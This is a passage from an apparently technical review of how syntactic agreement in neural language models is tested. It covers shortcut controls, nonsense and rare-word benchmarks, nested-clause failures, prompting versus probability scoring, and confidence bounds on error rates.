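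Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated the test with an n-gram model that uses at most the three preceding words. This model produced the same pattern for six of the seven sentence types. They then returned to the original LSTMs and shuffled the words of the 20 extra training sentences, which destroyed the syntax but kept the vocabulary. The pattern again appeared for six of the seven types.

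Both effects were smaller than the one in the 2019 study. Kodner and Gupta suspect that word order and vocabulary together explain the larger effect, but they did not test the combination, so their result doesn't show that LSTMs lack syntax. It does show that an n-gram model would also have met the 2019 criterion for syntax, which required only that the same-type effect be larger.

### Plausible meanings

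A model can sometimes find the subject of a verb from meaning alone. In Linzen's example, "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark", neighbourhoods and parks don't bark, so the subject must be the dogs.

Gulordava and colleagues removed this cue by replacing the content words in each original sentence with random ones, making nine nonsense versions of each. Each cell below gives accuracy on the original sentences, then on the nonsense ones.

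| System | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the more frequent form | 55%, 54% | 66%, 43% | 68%, 63% | 60%, 54% |
| 5-gram model | 64%, 53% | 63%, 43% | 72%, 62% | 74%, 57% |
| LSTM limited to the previous four words | 82%, 78% | 70%, 58% | 91%, 78% | 92%, 86% |
| LSTM with full context | 92%, 86% | 81%, 74% | 95%, 81% | 96%, 89% |

On nonsense sentences, the 5-gram model did about as well as always choosing the more frequent form, so memorised word sequences no longer helped. The full LSTM lost between 7 and 14 points but stayed well above both baselines. Plausibility and familiar phrases therefore can't explain most of its success.

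The LSTM's drop in accuracy on nonsense sentences overstates how much it had relied on meaning. Italian speakers took the same test, and their accuracy fell almost as much as the LSTM's, from 94.5% to 88.4%. Nonsense can make a sentence ambiguous. For example, in an Italian phrase meaning "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both people and the LSTM tended to take "pedestrian" as describing the rules.

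The English average also combines two opposite changes. When a clause separated subject and verb, accuracy fell from 90% to 69%. When the verb had to agree with an earlier verb joined to it by a word like "and", accuracy rose from 68% to 83%, because some of the original sentences had been ambiguous. For example, "need" could be a noun in "if you have any questions or need". Both estimates are imprecise because there were only 41 original English sentences.

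The LSTM limited to four words shows that the test involved short distances. An average of 3.6 words separated the two agreeing words in Hebrew, and 4.5 in Italian. When three words intervene, the minimum in this test, the word that determines the verb's form is the fourth word back, so even the limited LSTM can use it. On nonsense sentences, access to words beyond those four added 16 points in English and 7.5 in Italian, but only about 3 in Hebrew and Russian. The control is good evidence against plausibility as the explanation, but only for short dependencies.

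### Common words

Nonsense sentences still use fairly common words. FreqBLiMP, by White and Arase, tests whether grammatical preferences hold when the words are rare. It rebuilds all 67 sets of BLiMP in three versions of 1,000 pairs each, with nouns, verbs and adjectives from different frequency bands. The bands run from 3.5 to 5.5, from 2.4 to 3.2 and from 1.2 to 2.2 on a logarithmic scale, where 3 means about one occurrence per million words and each further point means ten times as many. A pair testing "this" and "these" might use "dealerships" in the middle band and "reformist" in the rarest.

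Rare words made the sentences much less probable but, as the small drop in average accuracy showed, hardly changed which sentence of a pair the models preferred. The stable average again combined gains and losses. These are averages for seven models:

| What the pair tests | Common words | Rarest words |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, all sets | 83.4% | 85.8% |
| Agreement across a relative clause containing an attractor | 66.3% | 74.7% |
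| Gender of words like "himself" | 97.4% | 90.1% |
| Which verbs can be passive (one of two sets) | 80.4% | 65.8% |

The losses came mainly where the answer depends on facts about a particular word. To prefer "Splicers weren't readjusted" to "Splicers weren't flounced", a model has to know that "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" doesn't, a fact that follows from no general rule.

Agreement improved with rarer words, probably because common words can mislead. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the incorrect "have" would form the natural sequence "sergeants have". This misleading cue is weaker with rare nouns. The median drop in score from an attractor in a relative clause was 24 points with common words and 17 with the rarest. So familiar word sequences can lower a score as well as raise it.

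White and Arase also checked whether the models relied on familiar word combinations, such as a verb with its usual object. Of the combinations they extracted from the original BLiMP, 9% never occurred in a large collection of American English. In the rarest band, 86% never did, yet average accuracy was only 3.7 points lower than on the original.

Some of the losses reflect the test sentences rather than the models. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 sets. In the sets where models had got worse, the speakers were unable to decide on 16% of the pairs with common words and 33% of the pairs with the rarest. Keeping only pairs that at least two speakers had judged as intended reduced the models' drop from 6.7 points to 4.2. (For this comparison, White and Arase asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable instead of comparing sentence probabilities.)

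### Simple rules that solve French agreement

Shortcuts can also depend on word order, and changing the vocabulary doesn't prevent these. *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, 2023) tests two kinds of agreement in French sentences from published books. The first is subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "Les chats que Noûr aime bien jouent dans le jardin" ("The cats that Noûr likes a lot play in the garden"). The second is agreement between a past participle and a preceding object, as in "les chats que Noûr a adoptés" ("the cats that Noûr has adopted"), where "adoptés" is plural because "chats" is.

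They compared an LSTM and a transformer with five shortcuts, each of which copies its answer from something easy to find in the sentence:

| System | Subject-verb agreement | Participle agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the first noun | 83.7% | 69.5% |
| Number of the nearest noun | 77.5% | 88.6% |
| Number of the nearest word marked for number | 66.9% | 60.3% |
| Most common number so far | 75.9% | 70.0% |
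| Number of the noun before the nearest "que" | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| LSTM | 94.3% | 82.1% |
| Transformer | 98.9% | 94.6% |

For participles, copying the number of the noun just before "que" ("that") scores higher than both models. This shortcut fails when another noun separates "que" from the noun it refers to. In "bureaux en métal qu'il aime" ("metal desks that he likes"), for example, it uses the singular "métal" instead of the plural "bureaux". Such cases are too rare to lower the shortcut's score much.

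Li and colleagues therefore grouped the sentences by how many of the five shortcuts give the right answer. All five work in about half the sentences, and none works in about 1%. When all five worked, the transformer was more than 99% accurate on both subject-verb and participle agreement. When none did, it was 94.1% accurate on subject-verb agreement but 73.8% accurate on participles. The LSTM fell below chance on the hardest sentences.

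The hardest sentences, where no shortcut works, also have a confound. The correct form is plural in 96% of the subject-verb sentences and 99% of the participle sentences, so always choosing the plural would score higher than the transformer. But a plural preference can't explain the transformer's 94.1%, because the transformer was more accurate on singular forms overall. That tendency to do better on singular forms may explain part of its poor result on participles.

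The transformer did better on subject-verb agreement than on noun-participle agreement, even though the subject and verb were farther apart. An average of 11 words or punctuation marks separated them, compared with 5 between noun and participle. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how often each kind of agreement appears in training. Nearly every sentence contains subject-verb agreement, but only 0.35% of the training sentences contained this kind of participle agreement.

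### Any verb, or only the likely ones

A rule of agreement applies to every verb, so a test that uses only a few verbs can't establish that a model applies the rule to all of them. Linguists call the ability to apply a rule to any suitable word systematicity. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) distinguish systematicity from likely behaviour, which is how often a model would choose a correct form when generating text.

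Let c be the words before the verb (for BERT, which also reads the words after it, the rest of the sentence). For each verb ℓ in a long list L, let ℓ₊ be the correct form and ℓ₋ the incorrect one. The equally weighted score (EW) measures systematicity. It is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable:

EW = (number of verbs in L with P(ℓ₊ | c) > P(ℓ₋ | c)) / (number of verbs in L)

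The model-weighted score (MW) measures likely behaviour. It is the share of probability that goes to correct forms:

MW = Σ P(ℓ₊ | c) / Σ [P(ℓ₊ | c) + P(ℓ₋ | c)]

Suppose the context is "The keys to the cabinet" and the list has four verbs. The table gives the probabilities that two invented models, C and D, assign to the correct and incorrect forms.

| Verb | Model C, correct and incorrect | Model D, correct and incorrect |
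|---|---|---|
| be | 0.600, 0.050 | 0.300, 0.350 |
| hang | 0.010, 0.015 | 0.015, 0.010 |
| jingle | 0.002, 0.004 | 0.004, 0.002 |
| rust | 0.001, 0.002 | 0.002, 0.001 |
| **Score on "be" alone** | **100%** | **0%** |
| **EW** | **25%** | **75%** |
| **MW** | **90%** | **47%** |

Model C would usually write a correct sentence, because "are" has most of the probability, but for every other verb it gives the wrong form a higher probability than the right one. It would get a perfect score on a test that used only "be". Model D gets three verbs out of four right but would still write an incorrect form more often than a correct one.

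Newman and colleagues applied both measures to GPT-2 XL, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT, all from 2018 and 2019, using about 1,000 verbs for each. These are some of the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Construction | Standard test | EW | MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject next to verb | 100% | 86% | 90% |
| Subject and verb inside a clause, as in "The bankers knew the officer smiles" | 89% | 65% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96% | 76% | 84% |
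| Across an object relative clause | 99% | 89% | 95% |

The standard test nearly always gave a higher score than EW, so it had overestimated systematicity. Accuracy was worst on verbs to which the models gave a low probability in the context, where scores fell by up to 40%. MW was usually higher than EW, so the models were better at the verbs they were likely to use.

Part of GPT-2's shortfall may come from predictions that are grammatical, because it reads only the words before the verb, and "The officer experience" can begin a correct sentence such as "The officer experience is overwhelming". But BERT also uses the words after the verb, and its larger cased version still scored only 67% on EW for verbs inside a clause. Both models scored lowest on a construction in which the subject and verb are adjacent, so failures of systematicity don't simply increase with distance.

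A test with a short list of verbs can also underestimate a model. For "The senators that the skater … are young", the standard test used "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT gave the incorrect "like" a higher probability than "likes". The verbs it gave the highest probability in that position, such as "meets", "encounters" and "sees", were all correctly singular.

White and Arase found that recent models did better at agreement when words were rare, but their test, FreqBLiMP, controls only for how common a word is overall. The older models did worst on verbs that were improbable after a particular subject, and such verbs can be common in English. The result therefore doesn't settle whether newer models have overcome this weakness.

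### Pairs with the wrong answer

All these controls depend on the test labelling the right sentence as acceptable. For 19 BLiMP pairs, at most half of the judges agreed with the label. Tang and Qu found 112 such pairs among 1,693 in Quebec French. A label without majority support isn't necessarily wrong, because dialects differ and some contrasts are slight.

One of the French pairs contrasts "La majorité des amis de Pierre organisent une fête" ("The majority of Pierre's friends are organising a party") with the same sentence using the singular "organise". The test counts the plural as correct, but the judges split evenly. The plural matches the nearby "amis" and the singular matches "majorité", so the pair can't show whether a model has found the right noun.

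Other pairs test knowledge of which words people approve of, not grammar. One category in the Quebec French suite by Beauchemin and colleagues tests whether a model prefers standard French terms to English borrowings. The sentences in one pair differ only in whether they use "copinages" or "plugs". Nearly all the judges chose "copinages", but most of the models that Tang and Qu tested preferred "plugs".

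Human checking is expensive, so developers might ask language models to validate the pairs. Tang and Qu tried this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. When the models had to choose the better sentence of each BLiMP pair, they agreed closely with human majorities but found only 9% to 20% of the unsupported pairs, compared with 47% for a single human judge. When the models rated each sentence separately, they found more unsupported pairs but also flagged many good ones.

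Good pairs that the validators flagged tended to be harder for other language models too. Tang and Qu used Gemini's ratings as their main filter to clean the English and French suites, then tested ten open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Among pairs that people supported, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those the filter had flagged than on the rest. Deleting everything the filter flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs didn't change it. Of the 426 French pairs deleted, only 85 were unsupported. A repeat in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points, and filtering raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random deletion did.

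Pairs tend to be difficult when any judge disagrees, and those flagged by one human were also 13.7 points harder for the models in English and French. The gaps were larger for pairs flagged by the validators, perhaps because the validators had learned from text similar to that used to train the models under test, though Tang and Qu did not test this explanation. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, so the problem mainly affects absolute scores.

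A claim about long distances depends on absolute scores. Suppose a model gets 140 of 200 pairs right at a distance of 20 words, or 70%. A validator with weaknesses similar to the model's flags 40 of the pairs, of which the model got only 12 right. Deleting the flagged pairs leaves 128 correct out of 160, or 80%. The model is the same, but its accuracy at 20 words now looks closer to its accuracy at short distances.

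### Passing several controls at once

One reply is that a shortcut might pass one control but is unlikely to pass many independent ones. Some researchers treat the question as largely settled for agreement. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, includes subject-verb agreement only to check its measurements, because current models already handle it well. But in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) still consider it an open question whether success on minimal pairs indicates genuine syntactic ability.

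The reply is sound if the controls are independent. Suppose that, before testing, a model is equally likely to use the rule or a shortcut. A model with the rule passes every control, and a model with a shortcut has a 30% chance of passing each one. The chance that a model with a shortcut passes four independent controls is then 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If a model passes all four, the probability that it uses a shortcut is also about 0.8%.

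But nonsense words, rare words and a long list of verbs change the vocabulary, but not the word order. A system that matches the verb to the nearest noun passes all three controls on any sentence without an attractor, because it only needs to know which words are nouns and whether they are plural. If passing the first of four controls guarantees passing the other three, the shortcut's chance of passing all four stays at 30%. The probability that the model uses the shortcut is then 0.3/1.3, or 23%, the same as after the first control alone.

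The evidence against shortcuts is strongest when a study controls for several of them together. The French transformer was right 94% of the time on sentences where five different shortcuts all failed, and its overall accuracy on subject-verb agreement was still 95.5% when Li and colleagues replaced the content words with random ones. None of the five shortcuts can explain both results, and neither can reliance on meaning. A combination of other shortcuts still could, so some researchers intervene on the model's internal activity instead.

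A model that passes two controls separately may still fail when they are combined. In the Italian test by Gulordava and colleagues, accuracy fell as the number of attractors rose, for both people and the LSTM, and it fell more steeply in nonsense sentences. A test that added attractors only to meaningful sentences would have underestimated their effect.

The main gap for long-range agreement is that these controls use mostly short sentences. FreqBLiMP's sentences average just under eight words. The French subject-verb sentences are longer, but Li and colleagues grouped them by the number of working shortcuts rather than by distance. A system that tracked the subject for 15 words and then used the nearest noun instead could pass every control in these studies at a distance of 10 words, even with attractors, and fail at 20.

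To detect such a system, a tester has to repeat the controls at each distance. Adding a nonsense version of every pair would double the 4,800-pair distance-test design to 9,600 pairs, though only the pairs with attractors would reveal the fallback.

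## When a failure does not show missing knowledge

Tests can underestimate models as well as overestimate them. A model that has learned a rule can still fail for other reasons, just as people who know a rule still make performance errors. Researchers have debated this mostly in the case of nested clauses, where adding three words to a sentence took several models from nearly perfect accuracy to worse than guessing.

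### Three extra words

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 on two kinds of English sentence. In the short kind, the subject of the inner clause is next to its verb, as in "The keys that the man holds are red". In the long kind, three words separate them, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". They compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of the inner verb ("holds") and the outer verb ("are").

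In the short sentences, the models almost always chose the right inner verb. In the long ones, their accuracy on the inner verb fell below 50% when the three nouns were plural, singular and plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are". Millière notes that GPT-3, a much larger model, also did no better than chance in this condition. Yet the GPT-2 models stayed above chance on the outer verb. Seven words separate "keys" from "are" and only three separate "man" from "holds", so distance alone can't explain the failure.

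A model that guesses gets about half the items right. A model that gets only 30% of 200 items right is more than five standard errors below 50%, so something is making it choose the wrong form more often than chance would. The inner verb should agree with the second noun, and the table shows which answers four simple rules would give there.

| Number of the three nouns, in order | Match the nearest noun | Match the first noun | Match the majority | Always plural |
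|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular, singular | right | right | right | wrong |
| Singular, singular, plural | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Singular, plural, singular | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Singular, plural, plural | right | wrong | right | right |
| Plural, singular, singular | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Plural, singular, plural | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Plural, plural, singular | wrong | right | right | right |
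| Plural, plural, plural | right | right | right | right |

All four rules fail in only one condition, when the nouns are plural, singular and plural in that order, and this is where GPT-2 fell below chance. An LSTM in the same study fell below chance both there and when the nouns were singular, plural and singular, which matches the failures of the majority rule. GPT-2's failures fit the majority rule combined with a preference for plural verbs, and Lakretz and colleagues found that every model made more errors when the correct verb was singular.

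But a model can score below chance and still have the right rule. Suppose the grammatical rule decides a share *a* of the items, a wrong rule decides a share *b*, and the model guesses on the rest. Where the wrong rule gives the wrong answer,

accuracy = a + (1 − a − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

Where the wrong rule gives the wrong answer, accuracy below 50% means only that the share of items decided by that rule, *b*, is larger than the share decided by the grammatical rule, *a*. Where the wrong rule happens to give the right answer, accuracy is 1/2 + (a + b)/2. If a model scored 35% in the first case and 95% in the second, and *a* and *b* were the same in both, the grammatical rule would still be deciding 30% of the items.

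### Practice and feedback

The words "Unlike Humans" in the title refer to an earlier experiment. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested an Italian LSTM and 61 Italian students on similar sentences. They expected the LSTM to fail on the inner verb of long nested sentences, because very few of its units could carry a noun's number past other nouns, and those units would already be storing the number of the outer subject. The LSTM's accuracy on these verbs fell below chance. The students also made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones, but stayed above chance.

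But the students had a good deal of help. Each attended two sessions of 270 sentences, and each session began with 40 practice sentences of the same types but with different words. After every answer, the screen showed whether they had been right. The GPT-2 models received only the beginning of a single sentence, with nothing to indicate what was being tested. The models also read English while the students read Italian, and the two languages differ in which verb form is more basic. In English, the plural "hold" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you", which may lead the models to favour it over "holds".

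The scores measure different things too. The students had to report whether a sentence contained an error, and their error rate is the share of wrong verbs they missed. A third of the sentences had a wrong verb, a third had another kind of error, and the rest were correct. A student who answered "incorrect" at random two thirds of the time would miss only a third of the wrong verbs, which looks better than chance. A model choosing between two verb forms can't lower its error rate this way. Checking whether a tendency to answer "incorrect" raised the students' scores also requires looking at how often they rejected correct sentences.

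Both Millière and Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describe a reply by Lampinen, who gave a model help too, by putting a few example sentences before each test item. He tested two versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex nested sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both versions improved with eight examples. According to Lappin, two examples contain less information than the instructions the human participants received.

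Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers. Even after the practice sentences, they seemed to be near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. People also did poorly in a newer experiment, reported in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), which gave each participant two practice items, then one sentence and one question. After doubly nested sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", native English speakers answered only 32.3% of questions correctly. They had five seconds to answer, and a late answer counted as wrong. Native speakers know how English relative clauses work, so failure after so little practice need not show missing knowledge.

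Lampinen both changed the model and added examples, so the reply shows that the original comparison was unfair, but not that GPT-2 had the ability. Size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. GPT-3 has more than twice as many parameters as the larger Chinchilla and still failed without examples, though Chinchilla was trained on more text. The cleanest comparison would test the same model with and without examples.

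### What two examples could teach

Even then, an improvement could mean that the examples helped the model use knowledge it already had, or that they taught it a shortcut for passing the test. Two sentences seem far too few to teach English agreement, but they could be enough to teach a shortcut.

Suppose the prompt contains one correct sentence whose nouns are singular, plural and singular, in that order, and another whose nouns are plural, singular and plural. None of the four rules in the table fits both sentences, but "match the first verb to the second noun" does, and it is right in all eight conditions. A model could pick up this rule from the prompt without working out which noun is the subject of the inner clause.

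A model may have learned from the examples only to match the verb to the second noun. A tester can rule this out by moving the inner subject. In "The keys on the tables that the man near the cabinets holds", the inner subject is the third noun, "man". Matching the verb to the second noun, "tables", would give "hold", so a model that still chooses "holds" is not just counting nouns.

The tester can also use examples without nested clauses, such as "The boys know the farmers". These suggest that the text consists of simple, correct sentences, but they don't show which noun an inner verb agrees with. If they help as much as nested examples do, the model must already have had the knowledge it needed. If only nested examples help, the result is less clear, because they might teach the model a pattern or make its existing knowledge easier to use.

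The students could also have learned to check the second noun, since they received feedback on 540 sentences built from a few templates. Their scores late in the experiment are therefore no better a measure of competence than Chinchilla's scores with examples.

### Plausible and implausible sentences

CenterBench, the test by Madhusudan and colleagues that uses sentences with one to six nested clauses, varies plausibility as well as depth. It has 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each depth, 360 in all. To make the implausible ones, they gave each noun a verb that belonged to another, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Six questions about each noun bring the total to 9,720. The easy questions ask what someone did, or who did something to whom. These are the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, on the easy questions, with and without its reasoning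 mode:

| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, Claude scored 80.9% on plausible sentences with six nested clauses but 43.0% on implausible ones, so the higher score greatly overstates how well it followed the sentences' structure. The lower score doesn't show that Claude lacked the knowledge to follow it, since with reasoning it scored 91.9% on the implausible sentences. It may have reached those answers differently, by writing out which noun goes with which verb, as people can do with pencil and paper when a sentence is too long to hold in mind.

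Some of the gap may also come from the verbs. In one implausible sentence with three nested clauses, a lion echolocates a skunk. "Echolocate" seldom takes an object, so the sentence is odd as well as implausible. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the verbs also breaks up familiar word combinations, but they regard this as part of plausibility.

The hard questions are less informative about syntax. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one hard question asks what series of events led to the dog's action. The expected answer is the mailman startling the dog, but the sentence doesn't say that this is why the dog barked. On the same plausible sentences with a single nested clause, Claude scored 99.2% on the easy questions and 44.5% on the hard ones, so the drop must come from the questions.

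Gemini 2.5 Flash failed one question for another reason. It reasoned its way to an odd relationship between two people, then answered that nobody in the sentence read the mailman his rights, although the syntax showed that the teacher did.

The human comparison is too small to help much. Twenty-four volunteers each read one sentence. Three people read each sentence, and no sentence had more than four nested clauses. On plausible sentences they scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% as depth increased. There was only one plausible sentence at each depth, so the final rise may only mean that the fourth sentence was easier than the third.

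### Newer models on nested clauses

Amouyal and colleagues asked 31 models the same questions they asked their human participants. On doubly nested sentences, GPT-5 and o3 answered 98% of questions correctly, GPT-4.1 90% and the largest Llama 3.2 model 88%. Some small models did worse than people. GPT-5 and o3 scored just as well with little reasoning as with a lot, while Qwen3 4B scored 33 points higher with reasoning.

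The prompts for these models contained worked examples, which could teach the format of the questions. Some examples had a single nested clause but none had two, so it is hard to attribute GPT-5's score to what it learned from the prompt.

The questions are limited because they always concern the innermost clause. For "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", the question is "Who did the student like?" In that sentence, "student" is right next to "liked", and the answer, "the teacher", is the noun just before "student". A model could therefore answer correctly without linking "teacher" to "called" or "man" to "sat". CenterBench includes questions about every noun, so it tests more of the structure.

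The two studies are therefore compatible. Recent models understand doubly nested sentences much better than people do without practice, but the CenterBench models had trouble with deeper and implausible ones unless they reasoned first. Neither study includes the strongest models of 2026. They also don't test agreement, so we cannot tell from GPT-5's 98% whether it would choose "hold" or "holds".

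### The effect of earlier sentences

Testers usually give a model each sentence on its own, although models train on long stretches of text. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 and five OPT models, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They put the same context, up to 1,000 tokens of other sentences, before both sentences of each test pair, so they could still compare the pair's probabilities.

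Random text from Wikipedia made almost no difference to accuracy, however long it was, so a long context alone does not lower accuracy. When the earlier sentences were correct examples of the same grammatical phenomenon as the test pair, accuracy rose by up to 20 points. When they all contained the same kind of error as the wrong sentence of the pair, accuracy fell sharply, by more than 70 points for the largest OPT model once the context was longer than 700 tokens. Sentences with other kinds of error lowered that model's accuracy by at most about 20 points.

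A loss of 70 points leaves a model with at most 30% accuracy. A model that couldn't tell the two sentences apart would score about 50% in any context. To score 30%, it has to distinguish them and usually prefer the wrong one. In this case, accuracy below chance is evidence that the model is sensitive to the grammatical contrast. Sinha and colleagues found that neither shared words nor similar grammatical links between the context and the test pair could explain the effect.

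The nested sentences are different, because GPT-2 fell below chance on them without any misleading context. But the experiment is relevant to Lampinen's examples. Correct sentences testing other phenomena helped only slightly, so examples seem to help mainly when they share the structure of the test. The experiment also means that testers should clear earlier test sentences from the context before each item, because otherwise a model's score on one pair can depend on which pairs came before it.

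### Asking for a judgement

Another way to test a model is to ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". It would know as much about sentence structure as any other model, but it couldn't answer the question.

Real models have a milder form of this problem. In 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were correct. Millière reports that the models did only slightly better than chance, tended to say yes, and often changed their answers when asked again. Another group then arranged the same sentences in minimal pairs and compared their probabilities. By this measure, the models got nearly everything right on most of the phenomena, except for nested clauses, on which people were also near chance.

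*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) examines whether a model's answers to questions about grammar reflect the same knowledge as its probabilities. Some researchers already rely on such answers, as linguists rely on people's judgements. The paper concludes that models do not have introspective access to their own knowledge of language.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to all 101 languages of the MultiBLiMP agreement test. They compared base models, trained only on text, with post-trained versions, trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They scored sentence probabilities and also asked each model which of two sentences was correct, with any reasoning mode switched off.

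A simple calculation helps to compare the two scores. Suppose that a model's probabilities favour the right sentence in a share *k* of pairs, and that when asked, it reports this preference a share *t* of the time and otherwise guesses. Its score when asked is then

asked = t × k + (1 − t)/2, so t = (asked − 1/2)/(k − 1/2)

The table applies this to the largest model Chen and Jumelet tested from each family.

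| Model | Base, probabilities | Post-trained, probabilities (k) | Post-trained, asked | Implied t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7% | 74.6% | 54.8% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% | 79.2% | 57.3% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.4% | 78.1% | 68.7% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2% | 79.5% | 74.0% | 82% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5% | 82.4% | 80.5% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 124% |

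Llama 3.1's probabilities show some knowledge of agreement in most of these languages, even though its answers to direct questions show almost none. For Gemma 4, the calculated rate at which the model reports its preferences is above 100%, which is impossible. Gemma 4 answered correctly on pairs where its probabilities favoured the wrong sentence, so its answers can't simply be reports of those probabilities.

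Chen and Jumelet conclude that post-training reduces grammatical competence, since every model in the table has a lower probability score after it. Gemma 4's probability score fell by 9.5 points. But its score when asked directly fell by only about 2 points, from 84.4% to 82.3%, which suggests that it lost less knowledge than the larger drop implies. The test format also changed from plain sentences for the base models to sentences inside a chat template, the markup that separates a user's turns from the model's, for the post-trained ones. Isolated sentences are unusual in a chat template, which may have lowered the post-trained models' scores.

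The two methods may test different abilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) argues that accurate judgements may draw on a real part of a model's knowledge of language that it doesn't use when it produces text. If that is right, a model could describe the agreement rule correctly and break it in its own writing, or the reverse, and neither score would be the true measure of what it knows.

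Comparing models tested in different ways is risky. Karakaş (2026), in *Clause-Internal or Clause-External?*, tested two models on what Turkish words for "self" refer to. One, trained further on Turkish text, chose the nearer noun about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o1-mini split its choices almost evenly. But the Turkish model's choices were measured by perplexity, while o1-mini was asked directly because it doesn't reveal its probabilities, so the difference could come from either the models or the methods.

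### When a failure counts

A failure is hard to interpret without a matched sentence that is easier in only one respect. Amouyal and colleagues asked people "Did the man hunt the deer?" after "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The expected answer is no, because the deer is the subject of "ran" and the sentence never says what the man hunted. Only 13.3% of answers were correct, but this rose only to 19.1% after "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which is much harder to misread. Most people probably inferred that the man was hunting the deer rather than misreading the syntax.

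The GPT-2 experiment does include matched short sentences, and the models were nearly perfect on those, also without instructions or examples. So the lack of help can't be the whole explanation for their failure on the long sentences. It could still matter if the models needed help only with harder sentences, as the students seem to have. The result is good evidence that these models did not reliably apply the agreement rule to inner verbs when predicting ordinary text, but much weaker evidence that they did not know which noun was the subject.

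Any failure on well-formed test items, whatever the cause, counts against the claim that a model's accuracy stays level at every distance. A model that needs examples to choose the right verb across a gap of three words is not robust without them. But before claiming that a model lacks the rule, the tester has to rule out other explanations for its failure.

Suppose a model gets 95% of pairs right when five words separate the subject from the verb, but only 55% at twenty words, with the same nouns and the same depth. The tester could repeat the twenty-word pairs after showing the model correct short-distance examples. The tester could then ask the model to choose between the two sentences, with its reasoning mode on and off. If accuracy rises to 90% after the examples, the model had knowledge that the first test missed, because short examples contain no long dependency to copy. If accuracy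 rises only with reasoning, the model can work out the answer but doesn't use the rule when predicting the next word. If accuracy stays near 55% in every test, while the five-word pairs stay near 95% under the same conditions, the most likely explanation is that the model's rule doesn't extend to twenty words.

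## From the lengths tested to lengths never tested

A model that makes no mistakes on a test of agreement at distances of up to 20 words could still make mistakes on other sentences with those distances, and it could fail at 21 words or at 40. We can use statistics to put an upper bound on the model's error rate at the distances tested, but not at untested distances.

### What a perfect score rules out

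If a model's true error rate is e and the test items are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in n items is (1 − e)ⁿ. A tester who sees no errors can reject, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would have produced a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The highest error rate left is the one for which

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors on n pairs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a model gets all 200 pairs right in one combination of distance, nouns and depth, the limit for that combination is about 1.5%. After 10,000 pairs without an error, the limit is 0.03%.

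This limit holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. A perfect score on 10,000 random Wikipedia sentences, for example, still allows an error rate of up to 11% on the 25 or so with three or more attractors. If the test stops at a distance of 20 words, n is zero for every greater distance, and the test sets no limit on the error rate there.

The items must also be independent, and pairs built from the same template are not. If 200 such pairs carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, a perfect score is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 14%.

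### Small error rates over many steps

An error rate too small to show up in a test can still matter when a task has many steps. If every step must be right and errors are independent, the chance of completing a k-step task is (1 − e)ᵏ, where e is the error rate per step.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
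| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

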